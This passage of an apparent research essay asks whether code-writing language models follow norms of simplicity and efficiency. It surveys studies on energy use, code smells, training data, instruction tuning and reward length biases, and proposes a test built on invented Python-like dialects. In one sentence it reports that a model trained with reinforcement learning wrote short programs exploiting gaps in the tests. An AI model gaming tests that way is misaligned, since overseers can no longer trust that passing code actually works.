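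Even the comparison with people changed with the hardware. Ordinary human solutions used 16 percent less energy than the models' code on the server and 3 percent less on the Raspberry Pi, but the models' code used 25 percent less on the PC. So we can't call one program more efficient without naming the machine. An expert in energy-saving software did better than every model on all three machines, by at least 17 percent.

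The problems leave little room for improvement. Apsan and colleagues used only problems that all six models had solved, with reference solutions of 3 to 22 lines. That fits the small savings on easy problems in the later study. Still, the expert's results show that some savings were possible, and the models didn't find them even with instructions about energy.

Kadam's re-evaluation, which used newer models, also found little benefit from asking for efficient code. An instruction that named efficiency among the desired qualities changed EvalPerf scores by −9.2 to +1.8 points across four models. None of them improved by more than the margin of error, and one clearly got worse. Ali and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found no prompting strategy that consistently saved energy across settings.

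The way Rekhi and colleagues selected their prompts may explain some of the contrast with their results. They kept the eight prompts that did best in a trial with three models, and two of those models, Granite and MiniMax, were also among the three with the largest savings in the full study. The eight prompts saved 34 to 49 percent in the trial but only 9 to 25 percent in the full Python comparison. The results are consistent with a real gap between default and requested efficiency that is large for some models, small for others, and easy to miss with the wrong prompt.

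### Faster programs among ordinary drafts

A model can also write faster code without being asked to. Hajizadeh and Jana sampled three programs from the same plain prompt, ran them and kept the fastest correct one. They then had the model improve it over two rounds, each time comparing a fast program with a similar but slower one. The table gives the scores on EvalPerf, which ranks programs against reference solutions of different speeds.

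| Model | One draft | Fastest of three drafts | After two rounds of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 81.5 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

Most of the gain came from choosing among drafts that the models had written without any mention of efficiency. This is good evidence that the models could write the faster programs, and it suggests that the speed of a single draft depends partly on chance. If a model had weighed speed against simplicity and settled on a plain program, its drafts for the same problem should usually be about equally fast.

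Small models can vary even more. *SkelDPO* (Yu, 2026) describes a trial in which Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote 300 correct programs for one problem. The fastest was up to three times as fast as the slowest, but most were no more than 1.5 times as fast as the slowest.

### Recognising the faster program

Software can choose the fastest of the three drafts by running them, but a model writing a single program has to judge speed from the code. Ramaswamy, Akbar and colleagues (2026), in *How efficient is your clone?*, tested this judgement separately from writing. They used CodeNet, a collection of programs submitted to sites that grade programming exercises, and grouped accepted programs by problem and language. Each group had 2 to 20 programs, averaging 14.5. The model compared the programs in each group two at a time until it had picked one as the fastest.

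Given only the code, DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and StarCoder picked the fastest program 35 to 38 percent of the time, and Claude 47 percent. A random guess among 20 programs would be right 5 percent of the time. When the models also received a short summary of each program's static features (properties that software can determine without running the code), the first three improved to 49 or 50 percent, while Claude fell to 44 percent.

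The summary contained only information already in the code, so without it the first three models must have been overlooking useful evidence. Claude picked the fastest program less often than those models did with the summary, but its mistakes were smaller. Its "efficiency gap", which measures how far the chosen program is from the fastest, was 1.83, compared with 3.05 to 3.36 for the other three. A little extra training changed those three models' success rates by less than two percentage points.

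Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. With the summary, StarCoder reportedly ranked the fastest program first in 50 percent of cases and among the top three in 94 percent. If so, the average of 1 divided by the fastest program's rank should be at least 0.65, but the study reports 0.54, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

The results still matter for the question of norms, because a model can't follow a norm of efficiency when it can't identify the faster program. Much of the slow code from models of CodeLlama's generation may simply reflect poor judgement of speed. Newer models can judge speed better in at least some cases. For example, GPT-5 mini preferred the slow greatest-common-divisor program but wrote that the other would be better for very large numbers.

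### Training on pairs of fast and slow programs

Direct preference optimisation, which other researchers used to make repairs smaller and programs shorter, can also be used to train models to write faster code. Yu took contest problems with at least ten correct solutions, ran each solution repeatedly, and labelled the five fastest as efficient and the five slowest as inefficient. This gave 2,880 pairs of fast and slow programs.

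Yu also wanted the model to learn what the fast programs had in common. For each problem, the method masks every token that doesn't appear in all the fast solutions, which leaves a "skeleton" of the program. It does the same for the slow solutions. Training then uses both the pairs of programs, with a weight of 0.8, and the pairs of skeletons, with a weight of 0.2.

The trained models scored much higher on Mercury's combined measure of correctness and speed. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score rose from 24 to 45 out of 100. But dividing each score by the pass rate shows that most of the improvement came from passing more tests.

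| Model | Pass rate, before → after | Average speed score of passing programs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 26% → 41% | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 12% → 48% | 0.63 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25% → 72% | 0.87 → 0.72 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 20% → 48% | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29% → 63% | 0.85 → 0.71 |

After training, three of the five models wrote passing programs that were slower on average, relative to the existing solutions, than before. Training may not be the cause, because the trained models also solved harder problems, for which fast solutions may be more difficult to find. Comparing only the problems solved both before and after training would settle this. The low initial pass rates also complicate the results, since some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

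There is limited evidence that such training generalises. Yu trained on one collection of problems and tested on two others, so the models didn't just memorise solutions. But all three collections consist of short Python tasks, and the clearest improvement was in correctness. Kadam applied 22 techniques for improving efficiency, including several kinds of training, to Gemma 4 31B. All 22 reduced running time on EffiBench, but only 9 improved the instruction-based score on EvalPerf. The gains may not have carried over to EvalPerf's problems, which differ from EffiBench's, or some may have been timing noise.

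### Slow code as restraint and slow code as waste

A model that writes a slow program by default and a faster one on request could probably have written the faster one from the start. This pattern alone doesn't show that the model lacks a norm of efficiency, because a programmer who follows Knuth's advice against premature optimisation would also write plain code first and optimise it when told that speed mattered.

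But that defence applies only when the slower program is better in some other way. The faster `prime_factors` has two more lines and one more branch than the slower one, and its stopping rule takes a moment to understand. If the function only receives numbers below a hundred, the slower version is a sensible choice.

Other slow programs have no such advantage. In one of Yu's examples, which removes duplicates from a list, the version that uses Python's built-in `set` took 3 milliseconds and the one that uses nested loops took 27. In another, which counts the passengers left on a bus, the slower program first converts the list of stops into a NumPy array. The faster program is also simpler here, or at least has one fewer dependency. Both norms favour the faster program, so a model that writes the slower one isn't avoiding premature optimisation.

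The energy studies don't distinguish between these two kinds of slow code because they mainly report energy and correctness, not whether the more efficient programs were longer or had more branches. Claude 4.5 Haiku's default Python code may have been a reasonable compromise if saving 39 percent of the energy took twice as much code, but it was wasteful if the more efficient programs were just as short. The same uncertainty applies to the expert's code in the three-platform experiment. The guidelines there included rewriting critical parts of a Python program in a compiled language such as C, which can save energy but makes the program harder to maintain.

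The size of the savings also matters. Knuth thought an easy 12 percent gain worth having in code where speed counts, so the advice against premature optimisation doesn't justify ignoring a 30 percent gain in such code. Contest problems often state how large the input can be, which gives a model some reason to write fast code even when the prompt doesn't mention speed. But a program that passes every test within the time limit meets the problem's requirements.

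These prompts usually omit how often the program will run. Rekhi and colleagues note that their energy-saving prompts used many more tokens, and generating tokens takes energy too. Suppose a longer prompt uses an extra 500 joules and produces a program that saves 0.5 joules per run. The program must run 1,000 times to make up the difference, so the extra energy would be wasted on a script that someone runs once but worthwhile for a function that a busy website calls every second. A model with a norm of efficiency should treat those two jobs differently, and testing whether it does requires varying how often the program will run.

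## Tracing coding habits to training data and post-training

If a model writes the same code for a script that runs once as for a function that runs every second, it may be repeating a habit from its training. Tracing the habit to its source is hard because the developers of leading models don't publish their training data. This is true even of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, whose parameters anyone can download.

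An open corpus wouldn't be enough to show whether a model writes simple code because it follows a norm or because it reproduces common code. For finding the largest item in a list, `return max(l)` is the simplest correct program, probably the most common one, and the one that a programmer who values simplicity would write, so both explanations predict it. Much of the corpus also comes from people who were trying to keep their code simple, so copying them tends to produce simple code whether or not the model follows a norm. Bad habits are easier to trace to the corpus, because programmers often write code that they advise each other against, and a norm wouldn't lead a model to write such code.

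### Flaws that people and models share

A code smell is a feature of a program, such as an unused import, a copied block or a function with too many inputs, that suggests a deeper problem. The program may still work. If a model just copied human code, each type of smell should be about as common in its programs as in its training data. But generation might exaggerate the most probable patterns, making common smells more common and rare ones rarer.

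In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) tested four models from 2021 to 2023, including Codex and GPT-3.5, on 1,000 small Java tasks. They used automatic checkers to count smells in the models' programs and in human solutions from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers. The human solutions averaged 19.4 smells and the models' programs averaged 31.7. The table gives the number per 1,000 programs for nine types of smell, excluding those that concern class design.

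| Type of smell | Human solutions | Average of the four models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished code, such as a missing default case | 3 | 13 | +342% |
| Inconsistent names | 4 | 44 | +1,006% |
| Redundant elements | 18 | 65 | +263% |
| Dead code | 86 | 66 | −23% |
| Careless handling of resources | 565 | 597 | +6% |
| Excessive complexity | 653 | 1,110 | +70% |
| Unexplained numbers | 851 | 1,325 | +56% |
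| Poor documentation | 2,314 | 3,041 | +31% |
| Bad alignment or placement | 11,150 | 20,858 | +87% |

The nine types have the same order of frequency in both columns, and the correlation between the columns is 0.998, or 0.99 without the last row. This is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because the checkers have many more chances to report some smells than others. Any line can have the wrong indentation, for example, but only certain statements can lack a default case. Two groups of programmers who had never seen each other's code might therefore produce much the same order.

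The increases over the human level don't track how common each type is in human code. The correlation is about −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine types, and the three rarest types grew the most. If models exaggerated common patterns, the common types should have grown most. If they copied patterns in proportion, there should have been no increase, unless their training data were sloppier than textbooks and highly rated answers. The training data quite likely were sloppier, since ordinary code on GitHub isn't selected by votes.

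The study provides less evidence about simplicity than its totals suggest. Indentation warnings make up about 78 percent of the overall increase, and nearly all the cases of "excessive complexity" are just overlong lines. The study also counts warnings per program, so longer programs have more of them. For the rarest types, the large percentage increases come from small counts, such as a rise from 3 cases to 13.

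In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared model code directly with a corpus. They ran a checker on about 450,000 Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a dataset that developers have used to train and test several code models. They then gave three models 1,000 function descriptions from the same dataset. The comparison below converts their counts to rates.

| Type of smell | Dataset, per 1,000 functions | Models, per 1,000 functions |
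|---|---|---|
| Names that break conventions | 296 | 93–116 |
| High cognitive complexity | 75 | 9–12 |
| Too many parameters | 29 | 9–12 |
| Nested if-statements that could be merged | 19 | 11–14 |

Here the models' code had fewer smells than the human code, and the largest relative drop was in cognitive complexity. We wouldn't expect this if the models copied smells in proportion to how often they appear in the training data. But the result doesn't show that the models prefer simple code, because they worked from short descriptions, as in Improta and colleagues' comparison of functions, and a function that leaves out half of what the original does has little room for complexity.

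Other evidence points more clearly to training data. According to Paul and colleagues, Feischl and Kern found that models translating a program into another language did not carry over its code smells. The translations had different smells that seemed typical of the new language. The models must have learned these smells in training, because the prompt didn't contain them. In 2022, Siddiq and colleagues trained small models on three datasets and found that the most common smells in the data were also the most common in the output. They did not test whether changing the data would change the smells in the output.

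### A score for the tendency to write flawed code

Counting smells in finished programs doesn't show how close a model came to writing something else. The "propensity smelly score", which Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) proposed in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, uses token probabilities instead. It starts from a human-written function with a known smell and averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the flawed passage:

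score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Each P is the probability of one token given all the text before it. The researchers treat a score of at least 0.5 as a sign that the model tends to produce the smell.

A made-up example shows why that reading is doubtful. In Python, `low < x and x < high` counts as a smell because `low < x < high` means the same thing. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the longer version:

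| Token | `low` | `<` | `x` | `and` | `x` | `<` | `high` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.67, well above the threshold. But the two versions diverge at the fourth token, where the model writes `and` only 10 percent of the time. The probability of writing the whole flawed passage is the product of the seven numbers, about 1.3 percent. The average is high because the rest of the passage is easy to predict once the model has started on it.

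Velasco and colleagues calculated the score for 13 types of smell with CodeLlama and Mistral, two seven-billion-parameter models. Ten types scored above 0.5 in both. Comparisons like the one in the example scored 0.80 and 0.77, although they were the rarest type in the dataset, with 128 cases out of 142,817. Functions with too many parameters were more common, with 4,738 cases, but scored only 0.40 and 0.36. The score therefore seems to reflect how predictable a passage is more than how often the smell occurs. The researchers suspect that the models learned the smells from public code, but say confirming this would take a separate study.

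Their later work, *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), examines what changes the score. It adds two versions of the score, one that uses the median and one that rescales each token's probability between the lowest and highest values in a reference sample. The researchers compared model sizes, architectures, prompts and ways of sampling tokens, adjusting statistically for code features such as length and number of identifiers. Prompts and architecture affected the score most, and changing the prompt could lower it substantially.

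Prompts affect a model's tendency to write flawed code, so training data alone don't determine it. The effect of architecture is harder to interpret because models with different architectures often come from different developers, who may have used different training data. A difference between the models could therefore come from the architecture or the data.

### Changing the training data

The clearest way to test the influence of data is to change the data and train again. Xue and colleagues used a language model to remove code smells from the CodeSearchNet functions, then trained two models on the result. After training, one model's code had 79.6 percent fewer smells and the other's had 83.1 percent fewer, so a model's habits can change a great deal with its examples. But about two-thirds of the smells in the dataset concerned names, so much of the improvement may have come from better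 names rather than simpler logic.

Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, came closer to measuring simplicity. They altered three collections of programming problems in five ways and trained four small models (one to three billion parameters) on each version. They also trained the models on the unaltered collections to separate the effect of the alterations from that of extra training. The table gives averages over the four models. The maintainability index runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores going mainly to short programs.

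| Training solutions | Pass rate, APPS | Maintainability, APPS | Maintainability, CodeContests | Maintainability, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.8% | 58.4 | 56.4 | 80.0 |
| The fifth with the most consistent style | 9.5% | 63.3 | 58.2 | 90.2 |
| Without faulty or suspect programs | 9.7% | 61.1 | 57.6 | 81.1 |
| Automatically tidied | 10.0% | 58.6 | 58.4 | 86.8 |
| With reworded variants added | 9.2% | 56.3 | 54.5 | 75.6 |
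| Rewritten by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2% | 55.1 | 52.8 | 77.6 |

Training on solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model, raised the pass rate the most but lowered maintainability on all three collections. If size alone caused the drop on APPS, the programs became roughly 30 percent longer. By the same calculation, training on the most consistent fifth made them about a third shorter. Some of the extra length may have been necessary, since the maintainability index also covers failing programs, and a more complete program is often longer.

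The results for Gemini's solutions also complicate the idea that models copy people. Many public datasets for instruction tuning consist of requests and answers that other language models wrote. A small model may therefore have learned to write long functions from a larger model rather than from human code.

Fewer experiments control pretraining, and the most relevant one measured only correctness. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026), general Python code made up 70 percent of a small model's pretraining data in every run. The other 30 percent was a varying mix of coding requests with answers, 12 synthetic tasks that involve skills such as search and planning, and 15 simpler tasks such as copying a sequence. After the same fine-tuning, the model solved up to 22.6 percent of the HumanEval exercises in 20 attempts when the mix was three-quarters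 coding requests and one-quarter the 12 synthetic tasks. It solved 19.5 percent when the mix contained only coding requests and 15.9 percent when it contained only the 12 tasks.

These figures don't show whether the working programs became shorter or less branched. Researchers could use the same design to find out by filling the variable part with plain solutions in one run and convoluted solutions to the same problems in another, then comparing the programs that the two models write.

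### What instruction tuning adds

Some developers release both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a version tuned to follow instructions. Comparing the two shows what the later training changed, even when the data are secret. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such pairs from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. The models either filled a gap in existing code or completed a function from its heading and description.

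In one example, the tuned model filled a gap with an extra conditional branch that made the program crash. To see how common such additions were, the researchers labeled 50 failures for each model and benchmark. The table shows the share of these failures in which the main problem was extra or redundant code. The last two columns show the approximate share of all the model's answers that failed for this reason, calculated by multiplying the first share by the model's failure rate.

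| Task and model | Share of failures, base | Share of failures, tuned | Share of all answers, base | Share of all answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in HumanEval, Qwen 7B | 10% | 48% | 3% | 18% |
| Filling gaps in HumanEval, DeepSeek 6.7B | 42% | 94% | 14% | 50% |
| Completing ClassEval functions, Qwen 7B | 6% | 48% | 4% | 20% |
| Completing ClassEval functions, DeepSeek 6.7B | 34% | 98% | 18% | 41% |

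The effect was much smaller on BigCodeBench, where extra code rose from 0 to 6 percent of failures for Qwen and from 16 to 22 percent for DeepSeek. An automatic count of unwanted function and class definitions also gave mixed results. When filling gaps, the base DeepSeek models added such definitions in about 1 percent of answers, while the tuned versions added them in 13 to 17 percent. In function completion, the rate rose after tuning for the two larger DeepSeek models but fell by half for the smallest.

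Much of this extra code probably comes from a mismatch between the task and the tuning examples, which typically pair a request with a complete answer. A model trained on such examples may rewrite the whole function when the user needs only one line. Continuing past what the user needs is different from choosing a complicated solution over a simple one, but it is still a side effect of post-training and makes more work for the reader.

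Chang and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B themselves on public data and tested it at 12 points during tuning. Its average score on filling gaps in code fell slightly, from 66.1 to 64.6, while its ability to follow instructions improved. These tests again measured correctness, so they don't show when the extra code appeared or which training examples caused it.

### How rewards could lengthen code

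Reinforcement learning can favour long answers even if nobody intends it to. When the reward depends on human judgements, developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Kadam cites a study by Singhal and colleagues that attributed most of the improvement in reward to longer answers and traced the problem to the reward models. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes a strong bias towards length in almost all current methods for training on preferences.

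In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training with a standard method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that took length into account, the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and their score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so better answers did not require the extra length.

A further bias can come from the training method itself. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, as the training for small repairs did. The difference, divided by the spread of the rewards, is the answer's "advantage". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the usual formula also divides by the length of the answer:

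weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Suppose a model writes two correct answers, 100 and 300 tokens long, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Weight of each token |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | +0.0033 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 |
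| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.0033 |

Training reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, but it also penalizes short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. The model therefore learns to write short answers when it is right and long answers when it is wrong. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than a model trained only on correct ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy did not fall.

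Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the two effects roughly cancel out in GRPO and are more noticeable in GSPO, a related method. The paper also notes that the direction of the bias depends on accuracy, and that high accuracy makes answers shorter. The bias might therefore shorten programs on easy coding tasks, where most attempts pass.

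The evidence for both biases comes from chat answers and from reasoning, mostly in mathematics. Kadam's review of 628 studies found none that measured either bias's effect on code quality or tested whether long reasoning leads to long programs. The experiments on these biases measure the length of the whole answer. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 100-token function, its answers could double in length without changing the function.

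Tests could encourage longer code more directly, because they can fail a program for missing a case but usually not for handling one that never arises. Here is a function with a check that may or may not be useful:

```python
def average(values):
    if not values:
        return 0
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

If all the tests use non-empty lists, the function gets the same reward with or without the empty-list check. If one test uses an empty list and requires the function to return 0, only the version with the check passes. When the model can't predict which tests will be used, adding the check can raise the reward and seems to carry no penalty. Over many tasks, training could turn this into a general habit of writing defensive code.

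Extra defensive code can sometimes cause a program to fail tests, however. A test might expect an error for an empty list that the added code handles silently, and every added line is a chance to make a mistake. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep more of the original code, the pass rate rose slightly. Reinforcement learning on tests can also make code shorter. CodeForge-MA's model learned to write very short programs that exploited gaps in the tests.

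The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' training experiment. Repairs added several times as much cognitive complexity when models were rewarded only for passing tests as when they were also penalised for unnecessary edits. So rewarding tests alone leaves room for extra code, at least in small repairs. Finding out whether it also causes models to write more code than they did before would require comparing the same model's programs before and after such training.

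### What copying explains, and why it doesn't rule out a norm

Copying common code is a good explanation for several habits. Models import NumPy where plain Python would do, as very many Python files do. Their code tends to have the same kinds of code smells as human code, and the programs they translate seem to take on faults typical of the target language. The short, familiar functions that GPT-4o-mini wrote for bare requests also fit this explanation.

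The frequency of code in the training corpus doesn't explain the differences between models so well. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 probably learned from much of the same public code, yet GPT-5.5 made far larger repairs to the same broken functions. The cause is more likely to be their post-training or data that only one developer had. Frequency also doesn't explain why tuned models add more code than their base models, which trained on the same corpus.

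*AI-Generated Smells* (2026) reports another pattern that copying doesn't predict. It found that more capable models wrote more bloated code, with parts that depended more heavily on one another, and that their faults differed from typical human ones. If capable models were simply better at copying, their code should look more human. Kadam found that stronger models' code had fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, but the two findings are compatible because a bloated program can have few issues per line.

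A broader version of the copying explanation could cover nearly all of these results. Models learn what kind of code follows what kind of text, so a request for clean code leads to the code that usually follows such requests. But a model that had learned these patterns in enough detail would also write simple code when simplicity mattered and fast code when speed mattered. Copying would then be how the model came to follow a norm rather than an alternative to following one.

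Human programmers also get their standards from teachers and other people's code, and language models are trained on the same kinds of material. It includes reviewers' requests for shorter functions, arguments about when an optimisation is worth the trouble, and edits that remove unused code, with explanations. Predicting such text well may require some grasp of what makes code needlessly complicated.

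Whether a model follows the norms of simplicity and efficiency depends on what it has learned from its training examples. Two models trained on the same corpus could handle the range-sum task differently. One may have learned only that such programs usually take a slice of the list, and the other that the choice between a slice and a table depends on the number of queries. Only the second would switch to a table for a million queries. It would then be following the norms, even though it learned them entirely from its training data.

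## Designing a test that separates a norm from a learned pattern

The simplest program for a job is often the most common one, so a model that copies common code and a model that follows a norm of simplicity will usually write the same program. Models do seem to favor common solutions. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models solve each of 1,000 contest problems 50 times. Each problem had two human solutions that worked in different ways, and the models' programs tended to resemble the one that was more popular among contestants, with an average correlation of 0.695. But contestants probably choose the simpler approach when they can, so popularity and simplicity may both contribute to that correlation.

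This experiment is a proposal, and its results are hypothetical. In half of the cases, the simpler program is the familiar one, and in the other half it is the unfamiliar one. The experiment then changes the circumstances of the job to see whether the model's choice also changes.

### Making the simple program unfamiliar

Suppose researchers invent two dialects of a small programming language that looks like Python but has only the functions in a short manual. In dialect A, the sorting function has its Python name, `sorted`, but the function that finds the smallest item is renamed `least`. In dialect B, the function that finds the smallest item has its Python name, `min`, but the sorting function is renamed `rise`.

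One task asks for the three smallest numbers in a short list, in order. In dialect A, the simple program is:

```python
def three_smallest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[:3]
```

A longer program finds and removes the smallest number three times:

```python
def three_smallest(numbers):
    rest = list(numbers)
    found = []
    while rest and len(found) < 3:
        smallest = least(rest)
        rest.remove(smallest)
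        found.append(smallest)
    return found
```

In dialect B, the same two programs call `rise` and `min` instead. This changes which program contains the familiar name, but not the length or structure of either.

| | Two-line program | Eight-line program |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | `sorted` (familiar) | `least` (invented) |
| Dialect B | `rise` (invented) | `min` (familiar) |

An invented library for ordinary Python would be easier to build, but the results would be harder to interpret. Python already has a sorting function, so a programmer who values simplicity has a good reason not to use a library's version. In the dialects, each operation has only one name, so using a more familiar name doesn't make the code simpler.

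Linguists have used a similar design to separate grammar from word frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) compared pairs of sentences such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", then rebuilt the pairs with rarer words. The average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, but the share of pairs in which a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A model's tendency to favor simpler code could likewise persist when the code is unfamiliar, and the dialects would test whether it does.

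But changing a name doesn't make the method new. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose training data included a function that identifies a credit card's brand from its first digits. The model reproduced the function with almost no overlap in the text. A model could likewise recognise "sort, then take three" under any name, so some of the tasks should use operations with no counterpart in Python. For these tasks, the researchers can control how familiar each solution is through the manual, by solving nine of its ten worked examples one way and one the other way, then reversing the proportions for half of the trials. Frequency in a manual isn't the same as frequency in a training corpus, but a simplicity effect that appears with both kinds of task would be more convincing than an effect that appears with only one.

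The researchers should also check that their inventions are new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented human languages, reports searching eight corpora for key phrases and the longest matching stretches of text. Such a search can't cover the undisclosed training data of commercial models, but it can rule out names and examples that are already public.

The language shouldn't be so strange that a model can barely write a working program in it, because then the model has no real choice between two programs. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 problems in deliberately awkward languages, including one with only eight single-character commands. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of the awkward languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Models still need documentation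 for a less extreme language. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, on one set of tasks in FORM, a little-used language for algebra, no model wrote a single valid program without it. But *To See is Not to Master* (2026), which studies companies' private code libraries, points out that a model may still use a function incorrectly when it has the function's documentation.

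### Separating the two effects

Suppose a model picks the simpler program 90 percent of the time when it is the familiar one and 20 percent of the time when it is not. The average is 55 percent, which looks like indifference. To see the effects behind it, the researchers convert each proportion p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Ninety percent means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. Twenty percent means odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of −1.39. Let s be the effect of simplicity and f the effect of familiarity, which helps the simpler program in one dialect and hurts it in the other:

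s + f = 2.20

s − f = −1.39

Solving these gives s = 0.41 and f = 1.79. As odds, simplicity favours a program by 1.5 to 1 and familiarity by 6 to 1. The odds multiply, so 1.5 × 6 gives the 9 to 1 in the first dialect, and 1.5 / 6 gives the 1 to 4 in the second. This model has a slight preference for simple code and a much stronger one for familiar code. Other results would lead to other conclusions:

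| Picks the simpler program when it is familiar | When it is unfamiliar | Simplicity effect | Familiarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 (1 to 1) | 2.20 (9 to 1) |
| 90% | 20% | 0.41 (1.5 to 1) | 1.79 (6 to 1) |
| 90% | 80% | 1.79 (6 to 1) | 0.41 (1.5 to 1) |

Two effects can always be fitted exactly to two percentages, so the fit doesn't test whether the effects really add. A third dialect, in which both functions have invented names, does test this. For the model in the example, odds of 1.5 to 1 predict that it will pick the simpler program 60 percent of the time. If it picked that program 90 percent of the time instead, familiarity and simplicity would be interacting in a way that a simple sum leaves out.

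With many tasks, the programs differ by varying amounts, and a logistic choice model can use all of the trials at once. If p is the probability that the model chooses program A over program B, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₁ × (length of B − length of A) + b₂ × (familiarity of A − familiarity of B) + b₃ × order

Here, order is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive b₁ means the model prefers shorter programs, a positive b₂ that it prefers familiar ones, and a positive b₃ that it prefers whatever comes first. Researchers use such equations to study other choices by language models. *PriceBench* (2026) fits one to hotel bookings, with terms for price and quality and a constant that accounts for the model's tendency to pick the first hotel. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) extends the method to longer lists of options, with a separate term for each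 position.

The order term matters even if every pair appears in both orders. Suppose coming first doubles a program's odds and coming second halves them. An unfamiliar simple program with odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) then has odds of 1 to 2 (33 percent) when it comes first and 1 to 8 (11 percent) when it comes second. The average of those two percentages is 22, not 20, so pooling the two orders slightly distorts the other effects.

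Length alone is a crude measure of simplicity. The equation can also include terms for branches and running time, but it can separate their effects from that of length only if the three don't always rise and fall together across the tasks. In some pairs, therefore, the longer program should have fewer branches, and in others the shorter program should run more slowly.

The test should have the model both write programs and choose between finished ones, since a norm should guide both. The same equation works for written programs, except that "order" means which function comes first in the manual.

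### Changing only the workload

Even a large simplicity effect could reflect a preference for short code whether or not it suits the task. The workload test checks for this with the range-sum task, in which a program can either add up a slice for each query or build a table of running totals. Every version of the prompt says that the list has 1,000 numbers, and only the stated number of queries changes. The times below assume a hundred million operations per second.

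| Queries | Slicing, at most | Building a table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 10 milliseconds | 0.02 milliseconds |
| 100,000 | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| 10,000,000 | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Slicing is the better choice for ten queries, and building a table is better for ten million. The test checks whether the model mostly slices at the low end, mostly builds tables at the high end, and shifts from one to the other as the number of queries grows. It doesn't need to define a correct switching point, because good programmers could disagree about the query counts in between.

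There is evidence that models change algorithms when the text around a task changes. *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports 46,535 trials that varied this text while keeping the task the same. One task asks for the sum of every run of k neighbouring numbers. Without any extra text, 86 percent of the programs that could be classified updated a running total from one run to the next, and 14 percent added up each run from scratch, which is slower but easier to follow. When the prompt stressed speed, 97 percent used the running total. When it stressed readability, 58 percent added up each run from scratch.

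Those prompts mixed reasons with instructions. The speed prompt included the fact that the function "is called millions of times per day", but it also called speed "the top priority". A model could have followed the instruction without using the fact. The workload test should give only the fact, because a model that writes fast code only when told that speed matters is following a request.

Responding to such facts is stronger evidence of a norm than a constant preference for short code. Suppose one model slices 95 percent of the time whether there are ten queries or ten million, and another slices 80 percent of the time for ten queries but 10 percent for ten million. The first model has the stronger preference for simple code, but a length penalty in training or a corpus full of slices would produce the same result. The second model's log-odds of slicing fall from 1.39 to −2.20 as the workload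 grows. A fixed push towards short programs can't cause that drop, because it would apply equally to both workloads.

The second model might still have learned a cruder pattern. Contest problems often give large input limits, and their solutions tend to use efficient methods, so a model may simply associate big numbers with prefix sums. A few variations on the prompt would test this:

- Irrelevant numbers: the function receives ten queries, but the project's ticket number is 10,000,000. A model that reacts to big numbers will build the table.
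- Workload in words: the function runs once for every visitor to a busy website, and the prompt contains no large number.
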